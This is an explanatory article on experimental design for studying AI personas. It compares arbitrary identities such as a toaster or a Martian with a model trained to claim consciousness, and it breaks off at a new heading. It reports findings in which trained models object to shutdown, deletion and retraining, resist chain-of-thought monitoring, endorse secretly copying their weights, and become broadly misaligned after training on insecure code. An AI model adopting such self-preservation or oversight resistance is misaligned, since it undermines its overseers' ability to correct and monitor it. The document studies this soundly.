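# Arbitrary assigned identities as comparison conditions in experiments on AI personas and values

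## Assigned identities, and why an experiment on values needs a comparison

An assigned identity is a self-description that experimenters give to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It may be plausible for a computer program ("I am an AI with feelings") or plainly false ("I am a pirate"). Researchers assign identities to find out whether a model's description of itself affects the values it expresses and the choices it makes. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe itself as conscious, and it then expressed wishes that were not in the training data, including a wish for lasting memory. They also trained a copy to describe itself as a toaster, and a reader of their work proposed trying a capitalist, a communist and a visitor from Mars. Such comparisons are needed because new values could also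 come from the training procedure, or from taking on any odd identity. Researchers who studied only the model trained to claim consciousness could not distinguish these effects from an effect of the claim itself.

### How a chat model gets its default persona

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they use a large collection of books, articles, code and forum posts to adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output, also called weights) until it predicts well how a text continues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well requires some model of the people in it. Their example is a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A program can continue that story sensibly only if it keeps track of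 what both of them want. So a pretrained model can write in the voices of many characters.

Post-training, the second stage, picks out one of them. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting its parameters to make the Assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and thoughtful. A persona is the character a model presents when it answers, including its traits, opinions and self-description. The Assistant is a chat model's default persona. Marks and colleagues think this character's traits explain much of what a chat model does, but they are unsure how complete the explanation is.

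A model can still take on other characters after post-training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three models while each played many roles, and found the Assistant at one extreme of the main line along which the roles varied. They concluded that post-training ties a model to that position only loosely. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or questions that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, often moved it away.

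### Three ways to assign another identity

The easiest way to assign an identity is with a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to specify how the model should behave, such as "You are a pirate." The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, and the identity disappears when the experimenters remove the prompt. Lu and colleagues assigned 275 roles this way, with five prompts for each, and had a second model judge whether each reply was fully in role, partly in role (still admitting to being an AI) or not in role at all. This kind of check is necessary because experimenters can't test anything with an identity the model never adopted.

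Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset, often made up of short questions and answers. It changes the model's parameters, so the identity persists without any prompt. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, wrote 1,200 question-and-answer pairs for each of five identities. In the pairs for one identity, for example, "I" refers to the model's file of parameters, and in those for another it refers to the process now running. They removed every pair that stated or implied a preference, so the training did not directly teach any preference that appeared later.

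Experimenters can also fine-tune on synthetic documents, such as invented reports and articles, that treat some claim as true. The 2026 post *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* used 6,903 generated documents about a fictional research consortium which concludes, in 2027, that certain advanced AI systems are moral persons. The model being trained applied the conclusion to itself, although it was not one of those systems. Slocum and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that this kind of training worked best when the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. Realism mattered much less. Such differences between documents are part of the dose, which is how much training or prompt text asserts the identity, and how strongly.

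Steering changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes each piece of text, and leaves its parameters unchanged. Experimenters collect activations from text that shows a trait and from text that lacks it, and use the difference as a direction, v. While the model writes, they replace its activation a with a + αv, where α sets the strength of the push. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares all three methods on 50 behaviours, applying steering at a single layer of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Lu and colleagues found that pushing models away from the Assistant made them more willing to identify as something else, and that pushing harder often had the side effect of making their writing mystical and theatrical.

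The three methods may work through some of the same mechanisms. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which a change of character involved the same internal directions whether a prompt or training had caused it. The size of the effect can still differ greatly. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* reports a test in which the model answered fifty questions about a dispute between an AI and its user. The share of answers siding with the AI rose from almost nothing to 38% after fine-tuning, and was much higher when a prompt supplied the same information.

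### Style, stated preferences and decisions

Suppose experimenters tell a model that it is a pirate. It greets the user with "Ahoy" and calls a spreadsheet a treasure map. These are changes of style, which covers tone, vocabulary, confidence and first-person talk. When asked what it likes, it says gold, which is a stated preference. Then a user asks it to put some savings into one of two funds, a steady one or a riskier one. If it picks the riskier fund more often than it did before it was a pirate, its decisions have changed too, but if it just recommends the steady fund in nautical language, only its style has changed.

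A persona can change a model's style a lot without changing its decision. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained models to take on eleven personas, and asked versions of Llama 3.1 8B where to buy steroids. They all refused, but in different styles. The caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one wrote about rivers carving stone.

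The distinction between stated preferences and decisions comes from economics, where what people say they prefer often differs from what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies it to language models by comparing the principles a model states in reply to general questions with its choices in concrete scenarios. In an interview about AI welfare, the model that had learned about moral persons called itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying its own parameters to survive deletion. But in five workplace scenarios, one of which required it to delete an AI system that had expressed a wish to continue existing, it behaved much like the model before training. Chua and colleagues list the same gap between statements and decisions among the limitations of their own study, since many of their tests recorded what models said about their preferences.

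Identities do sometimes affect a model's decisions. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), the study closest to the pirate's investment, models received a description of a person and divided money between stocks and bonds as that person would. They tended to put more into risky assets when the person was a man. In *More Than Just Style* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models towards the "Thinking" or the "Feeling" pole of the Myers-Briggs personality scheme and gave them a choice between machines with uncertain payoffs. The original Llama 3.2 3B chose the machine it had less information about in 74.3% of cases, and the Feeling version did so in 31.3%. When the researchers instructed both to behave like a Thinking type, the original model chose that machine in 78.6% of cases and the Feeling version in 66.3%, so about 12 points of the trained difference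 remained under identical instructions.

The two levels are sometimes hard to tell apart. Hao and Ho asked their models to approve or reject a proposal to delete their parameters. This resembles a decision, but the models had no tools and neither answer would have had any effect. Hao and Ho class the answers as stated preferences. A task in which the model has to edit a document, spend a budget or refuse a request gives better evidence of what it decides.

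### Three rival causes

Suppose that experimenters fine-tune a model to be a pirate, and it starts to favour the riskier fund. The pirate identity may have caused the change, but two less interesting explanations are also possible.

The change may come from retraining of any kind. Fine-tuning alters parameters that the model also uses for everything else, so unrelated answers can change a lot. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked the model Qwen3-14B for its favourite place, and it named New York City 75.8% of the time. After training on data meant to make it like New York more, the figure was 3.4%. Training on ordinary data with no such purpose reduced it to 0.8%, so the New York data, if anything, left the preference slightly stronger than ordinary data did. A comparison with the original model alone would have suggested that the New York data nearly eliminated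 the preference. In the same study, training on insecure computer code raised the share of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 45.40%, but secure code raised it to 47.85%, so the increase does not appear to be specific to insecure code.

Retraining can also damage a model. In one further test, the moral-persons model could leak evidence that other AI systems were being mistreated. It scored as alarming largely because it had begun to make up tool calls (requests to outside software), which has little to do with AI welfare.

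Alternatively, any new self-description might cause the change. Training a model to be a pirate also teaches it to talk about itself confidently and to stop presenting itself as an ordinary assistant. A model with that habit might express stronger wishes on many subjects, whichever identity it had learned. One commenter on *Consciousness Cluster* similarly suspected that practice in self-report on one topic could make a model more comfortable with self-report on related topics. The steering results also suggest this, since steering models away from the Assistant changed their behavior without specifying a new identity.

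The remaining explanation, which most studies are meant to test, is that this particular self-description changed the values. The target identity is the one a study makes its claim about. A comparison identity is any other identity that the experimenters assign in the same way to judge the target's effect. An arbitrary identity is a comparison identity chosen without regard to the values being tested.

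| Model compared with the target | What the two have in common | Causes the comparison removes | Causes that could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | The starting parameters and the test questions | None of the three | Any retraining; any new self-description; this self-description |
| Model trained on neutral data | Also the amount and format of training | Any retraining | Any new self-description; this self-description |
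| Model given an arbitrary identity | Also a new self-description, at a similar dose | Any retraining; any new self-description | This self-description |

The untouched model and the neutral one are already standard comparisons in related research. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tests whether a model can pick up a fondness, such as for dolphins, from sentences paraphrased by a dolphin-loving model. One copy trains on those paraphrases, another trains on paraphrases from a model with no special fondness, and a third gets no fine-tuning. Quirks of the paraphrasing, filtering or training affect both trained copies equally, so a difference between them points to the paraphrasing model's fondness as the cause.

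Hao and Ho come close to the last row of the table, because their five identities serve as comparisons for one another. The model that identified with its whole family of versions rejected a proposal to end that family 27 percentage points more often than the original model did, but it rejected proposals to end anything else, such as its current parameters or its goal, 17 to 35 points less often. A general rise in self-protection would have raised all of these rejection rates. Still, all five identities are accounts of what an AI's "I" refers to, so none is arbitrary in the way a pirate identity would be.

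### The specific shift

The comparison in the last row can be put as a number. Take any outcome with a score, such as the percentage of trials in which a model picks the riskier fund. Write Δ for the change in that score from the untouched model to a model with an assigned identity. With K comparison identities, the specific shift S is the change under the target identity minus the average change under the comparison identities:

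S = Δ(target) − [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(K)] / K

The numbers in this example are invented. The untouched model picks the riskier fund in 30% of trials, and the model trained as a pirate picks it in 58%, a change of 28 points. Three more copies, trained as a beekeeper, a piano tuner and a weather balloon, pick it in 36%, 40% and 44% of trials. Their changes are 6, 10 and 14 points, which average 10. The shift specific to the pirate identity is therefore 28 − 10 = 18 points.

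A copy trained on neutral data allows a finer split. If it picks the riskier fund in 34% of trials, 4 points above the untouched model, then the pirate's 28-point increase divides into 4 points for any retraining, 6 more for any new self-description, and 18 for being a pirate. This assumes that the three effects simply add up, which may not be true, especially when a score is close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move.

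The untouched model's score does not affect S, because it enters every Δ and the subtraction cancels it. Subtracting the comparison average of 40 from 58 gives the same 18. The untouched model is still worth measuring, because S would also be 18 if the pirate had stayed at 30% and the other three had fallen to 12%, which would be a different finding.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use a closely related design to study how training on narrow harmful data makes models misbehave more widely. For twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets, they trained a matched control on the same prompts with harmless answers, and the controls hardly changed. They also divide each change by the largest possible increase from the starting score, to make outcomes with different starting points comparable. In the invented case, the largest possible increase is 70 points,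 so the pirate's change becomes 28/70 = 0.40, the average comparison change becomes 10/70 ≈ 0.14, and the specific shift is about 0.26.

The specific shift needs a separate calculation for each outcome. Compared with the piano tuner, the pirate may show a very large shift in vocabulary, such as writing "Ahoy", a smaller one in how often it professes a love of gold, and none in where it puts the money.

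## The model trained to say it is conscious, and the toaster it was compared with

In March 2026 Chua, Betley, Marks and Evans published *Consciousness Cluster*, the study that prompted the toaster and Martian comparisons. They worked mainly with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that normally denies being conscious or having feelings. They ask what else changes in a model that says it is conscious, but take no position on whether language models are. They consider the question already practical because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 says it may be conscious.

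The model was trained on only 600 short questions and answers, in which it says that it is conscious and has emotions but is still an AI. The answers had to leave out every preference that the researchers meant to test. In a reply to a reader, the lead author, Chua, gives the example that the model can answer yes to "Do you have feelings?" but can't add that it feels angry about shutdown. That would teach the model what to say about shutdown, and the later test would only measure what the researchers had trained it to say.

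The researchers tested 20 preferences on subjects such as survival, moral status and the monitoring of a model's thoughts. Some tests were single questions, and others were longer conversations in which an automated auditor played a human user and worked with the model on a shared task. They repeated the training on Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, two models whose parameters anyone can download.

### Which preferences moved

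The largest shifts in GPT-4.1 concerned self-preservation, autonomy and privacy of thought. The trained model objected to shutdown, deletion of its parameters and changes to its persona, and sometimes said that shutdown made it sad. It said it wanted more independence and disliked chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It also said that AI systems deserve moral consideration and are more than tools. The researchers call this group of preferences the consciousness cluster. The underlying idea is roughly that a model's thinking has value in itself and so deserves protection from shutdown, surveillance and manipulation.

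Training did not clearly make the model want a physical body or change its attitude to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke a model into bad behaviour). These results are useful because a model that had merely become more demanding would probably have asked for a body too. The model also expressed more empathy towards humans, which is hard to explain as a general rise in self-interest.

Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 moved in the same directions as GPT-4.1, but less, so the evidence for a strong effect comes mostly from GPT-4.1. One commenter saw almost no effect on DeepSeek's attitude to most kinds of safety research in the longer conversations, except on its attitude to being lied to during evaluations, and wondered whether GPT-4.1 was simply an odd model. Chua answered that the team's earlier experiments on how training generalises had also given weaker results with Qwen and DeepSeek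 models.

The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 with no fine-tuning or special prompt, and on several preferences the two scored much like the trained GPT-4.1. Anthropic trained these models on much more than how they describe themselves, so their scores are weak evidence about the effects of claiming to be conscious. The scores do suggest that the cluster is more than a by-product of 600 unusual training examples.

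### The edits to a monitoring proposal

Most of these results are stated preferences. The best evidence about decisions comes from a task in which the user and the model write a proposal for analysing language models' reasoning for safety purposes. When the user asked the trained GPT-4.1 for its contribution, it sometimes added clauses that limited surveillance and protected the privacy of the models' reasoning. The researchers don't count these edits as misaligned, because the user had asked for the model's own ideas and the model did not hide the edits.

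These edits are decisions, but the user invited them. Asking a model what it would add to a monitoring proposal is close to asking for its opinion of monitoring, so the model could write the clause for the same reason that it would voice the objection. The edits would be stronger evidence if the user had only asked the model to correct the spelling and it had added the clauses anyway.

The researchers saw nothing of that kind. The models acted on their new preferences only when a prompt explicitly gave them the chance, and they kept helping with tasks they said conflicted with those preferences. On one set of questions, designed to detect broad misalignment after narrow training, the model sometimes talked about wanting unlimited autonomy in one of ten prompt settings. It said it wanted the autonomy so that it could keep assisting users.

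### What the other comparisons rule out

The untouched GPT-4.1 shows that the preferences were absent before training. It can't show which part of the training brought them in.

The researchers trained another copy of GPT-4.1 to say that it is not conscious, using short answers in the same format as the conscious-claiming model's. GPT-4.1 already said this, so the training covered the same subject without giving the copy a new self-description. If training on short answers about consciousness were enough to shift the model's preferences, this copy should have shifted too. The researchers report a broad shift in the conscious-claiming model relative to their baselines, which counts against that explanation.

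Other evidence also suggests that the topic of consciousness alone has little effect. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) had GPT-4.1 write about consciousness as a concept and then asked what, if anything, it was experiencing. It reported an experience in none of 50 trials. After a prompt to focus on its own focusing, it reported one in all 50.

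A copy trained to deny consciousness may not be a perfectly neutral comparison, though. Marks and colleagues warn that a model trained to disclaim moral status may learn to present a character who privately believes it has moral status and is lying. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) relies even more on an opposite, since its only trained comparison is a model rewarded for sounding less human.

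The researchers trained another copy to say that it is a conscious human, because humans value survival, privacy and autonomy, and a model might pick up all three by becoming more human-like. If that were happening, this copy should have shown the same pattern as the one trained to say it is a conscious AI. They report that it behaved "somewhat differently", and that the conscious-claiming GPT-4.1 always described itself as an AI when asked. Both findings make simple imitation of humans a less likely explanation. It is unclear how much less likely, because "somewhat" could mean a small difference in tone or an entirely different set of preferences.

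Finally, the researchers gave the original GPT-4.1 a system prompt telling it to act as if it were conscious. Its preferences generally moved in the same directions as the fine-tuned model's, but much further. This is the least decisive of the comparisons. The prompted model is knowingly playing a conscious AI, and one would expect the resemblance if the fine-tuned model were doing the same, but also if both models simply drew on the same ideas about what conscious AIs want.

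### Being a toaster and running on one

The toaster is the only arbitrary identity in the study, and the authors describe it in two ways. Their post mentions a model trained "to be a toaster", while Chua says in a reply that they trained the model to answer that it is running on a toaster. The second description is probably more accurate because it is more specific. The difference affects what the comparison can rule out.

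Asked what it is, a copy of the model trained to say it is a toaster might answer, "I'm a toaster. I brown bread." A copy trained to say it runs on a toaster might answer, "I'm an AI model, and my hardware is a toaster." (Both answers are invented.) The first copy no longer describes itself as an AI. Many of the 20 questions don't apply to a toaster, which has no reasoning to monitor and no parameters to delete, so this copy's scores could stay flat because the questions made no sense for it. The second copy can answer every question because it still describes itself as an AI, with one absurd claim about its hardware.

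The second is therefore the closer match to the conscious-claiming model, which also stayed an AI and learned something new about itself. It tests whether repeating any strange claim about oneself over a few hundred short answers is enough to change a model's preferences. Chua reports no significant differences in behaviour between the toaster copy and the untouched GPT-4.1. Δ for the toaster is close to zero, so subtracting it to get the specific shift leaves almost all of the change in the conscious-claiming model. A small shift could still have gone undetected, particularly with few training runs, and one commenter disputed how the study calculated its error bars.

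The comparison with the toaster copy leaves other explanations open. GPT-4.1 may have acquired new preferences because it got used to describing feelings in the first person. If so, a copy trained only to describe its hardware would not acquire them. A better test would be a comparison identity that has feelings but doesn't claim to deserve anything, such as an AI that talks with great emotion about its fondness for lighthouses. The comparison also can't rule out that the new preferences came from giving up the Assistant persona, because the toaster copy could keep that persona, unlike a copy trained to be a pirate or a Martian.

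The model trained on the toaster claim may also not have come to believe it. *Believe It or Not* found that fine-tuning on documents often gives a model false beliefs that survive scrutiny, but that beliefs contradicting basic knowledge are brittle. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The claim that a language model is running on a toaster is about as implausible, whereas the idea that an AI might be conscious contradicts no well-known fact. If a toaster copy repeats its trained lines but abandons them when questioned, it hasn't really acquired a new self-description, and its flat scores would be weak evidence about the effects of new self-descriptions. Researchers can check by asking questions the training never covered, such as whether the model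 could run faster on better hardware and what it is running on now.

### Answers in the model's own style

A commenter on *Consciousness Cluster* read the training data and objected that the answers didn't sound like anything an AI would write. The commenter suggested that training on a narrow claim might affect a model's answers on other subjects only when the training text is unlike the model's own writing. To test this, the researchers could instruct GPT-4.1 to role-play a conscious AI with emotions, collect its answers to the same questions, and train an ordinary copy on those answers without the instruction. The copy would learn the same claim in the model's own style. If the commenter was right, the effect on other subjects should be smaller.

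Chua first pointed out that the toaster answers had been just as foreign in style, with no significant effect on behaviour. Chua then ran the proposed experiment with the same number of examples and training settings, and the effect grew without the foreign style, which surprised both of them. This is good evidence against the objection in its original form, since the foreign style can't have been necessary for the effect.

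Chua's explanation, offered after the fact, is that the answers in the model's own style were longer and said more about consciousness and emotions than the original answers. If so, the copies differed in how much they were trained on these subjects as well as in style, although both had learned from the same number of examples. The system prompt, which also repeats the claim of consciousness with every question, still had the strongest effect overall.

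A second possible explanation is that the training answers taught the preference directly, since a model role-playing a conscious AI at length may well mention that it would hate to be switched off. The commenter proposed having another model filter out such answers, and thought any remaining influence would be small.

Comparison identities therefore need to match the length and style of the training answers as well as the number of examples. The toaster copy that did not shift was trained on short answers, so it is a reasonable match for the original conscious-claiming model but a poor one for the stronger version. To isolate the effect of consciousness in that version, researchers would need a toaster copy trained on long answers in GPT-4.1's own style that reflect on being a toaster. If that copy also began to object to monitoring, part of the stronger effect would come from talking about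 oneself at length.

Even the number of words is only a stand-in for what matters, which is how firmly the model has learned the identity. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured this for other kinds of persona. They trained five models to give, for example, unsafe medical advice, and then counted unsafe answers both on medicine and on subjects absent from training, such as home repairs. For a given pair of subjects, the two rates followed roughly the same line across models and training settings:

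Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The slope β describes how readily the behaviour spreads. In an invented example with α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 31% of home-repair questions. If it gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, the home-repair figure would be 50%, and at 98% it would be about 69%. Longer training or a higher learning rate mostly moved a model along the line, so a behaviour the model had learned more firmly also spread further.

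If assigned identities follow a similar rule, a comparison between two of them is fair only when the model has learned both equally well. Researchers could measure how often each copy states its identity in reply to new questions, and keep training until the conscious AI and the toaster both do so, say, 90% of the time. A difference in their other preferences would then reflect how readily each identity spreads, which is what researchers want to measure. They would also have to train the same parts of the model for both identities, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour spread less when only the last layers were adjusted. That study's personas were unsafe and sycophantic ways of answering, so nobody yet knows whether the rule holds for self-descriptions.

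### Four readings of the result

Even if the comparisons are sound and the claim of consciousness caused the shift, it is still unclear what happened inside the model. The study and its readers offer four explanations.

Chua uses "new preferences" in a modest sense, to mean preferences that the trained model expresses and the original GPT-4.1 did not, though they may well come from pretraining. The comparisons support this claim. There is little evidence so far for new preferences in the stronger sense of standing values that guide what the model does whether or not anyone asks about them, since the model edited proposals only when invited to and subverted nothing.

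According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, fine-tuning, like the post-training before it, adjusts which of the characters learned in pretraining the model presents. Training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. This would explain why, in one experiment they describe, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the nineteenth century might. On this reading, the 600 answers moved GPT-4.1 towards the kind of AI character who says "I am conscious", and the model took on that character's other wishes too.

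Evidence from models' internal activity suggests that training can work like this. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o in which training on narrow harmful data strengthened a pattern of activity that also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) traces directions for traits such as "evil" back to early pretraining and finds that they can still steer the finished chat model. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) suggests checking how much of a chat model's behaviour is already present in the base model, which has had only pretraining. For the conscious-claiming model, the matching experiment would give a base model the opening of a story about an AI that says it is conscious, then check whether the AI in its continuation objects to monitoring and shows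 no interest in a body.

It is an open question how much of a model's behaviour its character explains. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, expresses confidence that the theory is an important part of the explanation, but less confidence that it is complete or will hold for future systems. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum critique, argues that it is incomplete even for present models. Marks and colleagues themselves report a result that fits the theory awkwardly, because the Assistant's preferences affected words that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be speaking. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a sentence in a user's message, in which a coin toss decides between a task the model likes and a harmful one. It wrote "heads", which led to the task it likes, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

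One commenter on *Consciousness Cluster* thinks that GPT-4.1 already had views about how people should treat a conscious AI. On this account, training added the premise "you are a conscious AI", and the model then applied those views to itself. The commenter calls the result "mostly ChatGPT having ChatGPT preferences".

This account overlaps with the selection of a character, because both draw on material from earlier training. But selecting a character brings in its whole personality, including traits that no moral argument would imply, whereas a changed premise should affect only the opinions that depend on it and leave the helpful Assistant otherwise unchanged. The model that wanted unlimited autonomy so that it could keep assisting users fits the changed-premise account rather well.

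The reader who proposed the Martian leaned towards role-play as the explanation. The prompted and fine-tuned models behaved alike, the models stayed cooperative, and the effects were weaker in tasks than in self-reports. To this reader, these results suggested that the model was producing the right words for a conscious AI without having adopted its aims.

One experiment goes against a simple version of the idea. Berg and colleagues identified patterns of internal activity in Llama 3.3 70B associated with deception and role-play, and turned them up or down while the model answered whether it was conscious. Claims of consciousness became almost universal when the researchers suppressed the patterns and rare when they amplified them, the opposite of what we would expect if the claims were a performance. But this was a different model, which had reached the claim through a prompt about self-reference,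 and the researchers tested only the claim, so the preferences that go with it could still be part of an act.

Two further experiments could separate role-play from the alternatives. The first is to challenge the model's claims. *Believe It or Not* tested beliefs by instructing the model to answer from common sense instead of what it had learned in training, and by having it debate a second model that attacked the belief over four turns. Beliefs that came only from a system prompt often collapsed, while most of those instilled by training on documents held. Chua and colleagues trained on short answers, so their model's claims might collapse or hold. If it gave up its objections to shutdown as readily as the prompted version did, role-play would be the better description.

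The second comparison would change how the training presents the claim to be conscious. Marks and colleagues compare praising a child for bullying with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Models show a similar difference. Training on insecure code makes them broadly misaligned, but training on the same code does not have this effect if the user's message explicitly asks for insecure code. Researchers could add a request to play a conscious AI to each of the 600 questions, train another copy, and test it without the request. If this copy's preferences barely changed, the original model had learned more than how to act the part.

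### How an untouched model rates the treatment of a conscious AI

The commenter who favours the third account tested it by asking the original GPT-4.1 to imagine a new type of AI that is certain to be conscious, and to rate 20 possibilities from −5 (bad) to +5 (good). Claude Opus 4.6 had adapted the possibilities from the study's 20 preferences. The ratings correlated with the study's results at r = 0.77 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Some of the ratings appear below, next to the trained model's results.

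| Possibility | Untouched GPT-4.1's rating for a conscious AI | GPT-4.1 after training to claim consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Others grant it moral consideration | +5 | Says that it deserves this |
| It gets greater autonomy | +4 | Among the largest shifts |
| It gets memory that lasts between sessions | +3 | Wants this |
| It gets a physical body | +2 | No clear change |
| Humans red-team it | 0 | No clear change |
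| Humans monitor its reasoning | −2 | Among the largest shifts |
| Humans shut it down to free up computing power | −4 | Among the largest shifts |
| Humans delete its parameters | −4 | Among the largest shifts |
| Humans alter its values and persona without asking | −5 | Among the largest shifts |

The agreement is impressive for such a simple test, and it includes neutrality about red-teaming. But the untouched model's answers rated a body as mildly good for a conscious AI, while the trained model's answers showed no clear wish for one. The untouched model's answers were also only mildly against the monitoring of reasoning, which became one of the main complaints in the trained model's answers.

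The commenter called this a low-effort experiment, with one prompt and one answer. The sample of twenty items is also small. Even if the items were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.50 to 0.90. They aren't fully independent, since shutdown and deletion are nearly the same question.

A larger problem is that the test has no comparison condition of its own. Some of the ratings would probably be similar for any AI. GPT-4.1 gave +4 to a conscious AI that genuinely cares about humans and −2 to one that holds negative views of them, and it's hard to see why consciousness should matter to either rating. Items like these raise the correlation without providing evidence about conscious AIs. The remedy is to have GPT-4.1 rate the same 20 possibilities for an AI that is certain not to be conscious, subtract those ratings, and see whether the differences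 still predict the study's results. Some ratings also mix the AI's interests with everyone else's. For example, GPT-4.1 gave −2 to less human oversight and cited safety as one reason.

Chua agreed that most of the preferences were as expected, but asked about the exceptions. Claude Opus 4.0 and DeepSeek both talk less about autonomy than the trained GPT-4.1 does. Chua also asked why the training produced a model that is kind to humans, when pretraining text is full of conscious machines that turn on their makers. The commenter answered that models also differ in their moral opinions (Claude gave somewhat different ratings to the same questions), and that chatbots that start claiming consciousness by themselves are not usually hostile. The first answer suggests that a better test would be to collect ratings from each model and see whether they predict that model's own shifts better than another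 model's. If DeepSeek's ratings were lukewarm on autonomy, the third account would explain one of Chua's exceptions.

### What each reading predicts for a toaster and a Martian

The four accounts make different predictions about the toaster and the Martian, though neither seems at first to have much to do with consciousness. The predictions for the toaster assume a copy of the model that says it runs on a toaster.

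| Account | An AI that runs on a toaster | A visitor from Mars |
|---|---|---|
| New preferences, in the strong sense | No new values, unless training on any self-description creates them | Perhaps a set of standing values that affect decisions nobody asked about |
| Selection of a character | The traits of whoever says such things, perhaps a joker; little interest in monitoring | A whole science-fiction character, with traits that no moral view implies, such as secrecy or homesickness |
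| Old moral views, newly applied | No change, because hardware makes no difference to how an AI should be treated | Claims to moral consideration, survival and privacy, made by an otherwise ordinary Assistant |
| Role-play | Jokes about bread when the question invites them | Large changes in style and stated preferences, small ones in decisions, all easy to break off |

The flat result for the toaster fits every row. It helps rule out retraining and odd self-descriptions as causes of the shift, but it can't show which account is right. Training a copy of GPT-4.1 to say it is a Martian would be more informative, because the accounts predict different results. If the copy asked for privacy but otherwise behaved as GPT-4.1 always does, that would favour the model's old moral views as the explanation. If it began to hide its plans from users, that would look more like a selected character.

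The third account also gives numerical predictions before any training. Researchers can ask the original model how people should treat a visitor from Mars, or an AI that runs on a toaster, and compare its ratings with what the trained copies later say about themselves. Using prompts instead of training to assign the identities would take less work. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) already measures the preferences of one model, Gemma-3-27B, over 500 tasks under fifteen prompted personas, and adds another persona, Aura, whose prompt describes it as having subjective experience.

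The Martian, however, has a serious flaw as a comparison identity, because Martians in stories are nearly always conscious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that objections to shutdown rise by 30 points in the conscious AI, 24 in the Martian and none in the toaster. The shift specific to the conscious AI is then 30 points when measured against the toaster, 6 against the Martian and 18 against the average of the two. The 6-point figure would not show that consciousness hardly matters, since the Martian copy might object to shutdown because it, too, now describes itself as conscious.

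The reader who proposed the Martian, the capitalist and the communist also wanted to use them to test how central the concept "conscious agent" is in the model. If a communist and a Martian changed the model's decisions as much as a conscious AI did, consciousness would be one of many identities that can do this. It would stand out only if the others changed how the model talks but not what it decides. The reader drew the opposite inference, which is less natural, writing that "conscious agent" would seem more central if the other identities changed deeper behaviour as well as style.

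## Choosing a comparison identity: what each kind rules out

The communist and Martian identities have only been proposed, but researchers have already tried several other comparisons on retrained and steered models: harmless data in the same format, the opposite identity, a generic version of the same training, and a placebo for an internal direction. Each comparison holds something different constant. Some had effects of their own, and a toaster identity could too.

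### Harmless data in the same format

In 2025, Betley, Evans and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on code with security holes. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Experts in a preregistered survey had failed to predict it.

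One comparison copy trained on secure code, with the same subject and format but no security holes. Another trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither became broadly misaligned. The secure-code result makes it unlikely that fine-tuning on code is enough to cause the misalignment. The educational result is more informative because that copy learned to give the same kind of insecure answer, so the security holes can't have been enough either. This fits the persona selection model, since someone who slips a vulnerability into a stranger's program is a different sort of character from someone who writes one for a class.

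Later work raised doubts about both comparisons. In the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, secure code raised the share of unsafe answers slightly more than insecure code did. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models given the educational training still wrote insecure code about as often as the misaligned models. The educational models also gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when a system prompt mentioned teaching a class on cybersecurity, which doesn't ask for anything harmful, while the original model gave none. So the educational training had taught some of the same bad behaviour and linked it to a cue that the usual tests left out.

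A toaster copy could behave the same way. It might answer questions about shutdown normally in an ordinary chat, but differently after a remark about its hardware. Researchers can check by asking every copy each test question twice, once on its own and once after a short exchange in the style of that copy's training data.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a reason why the effects of narrow training spread. A model can learn to misbehave only on the trained task, but misbehaving everywhere is a more stable and efficient solution. If this also holds for identities, training may more easily turn a model into a generally odd character than leave it an ordinary Assistant with one odd belief about its hardware.

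### The opposite identity

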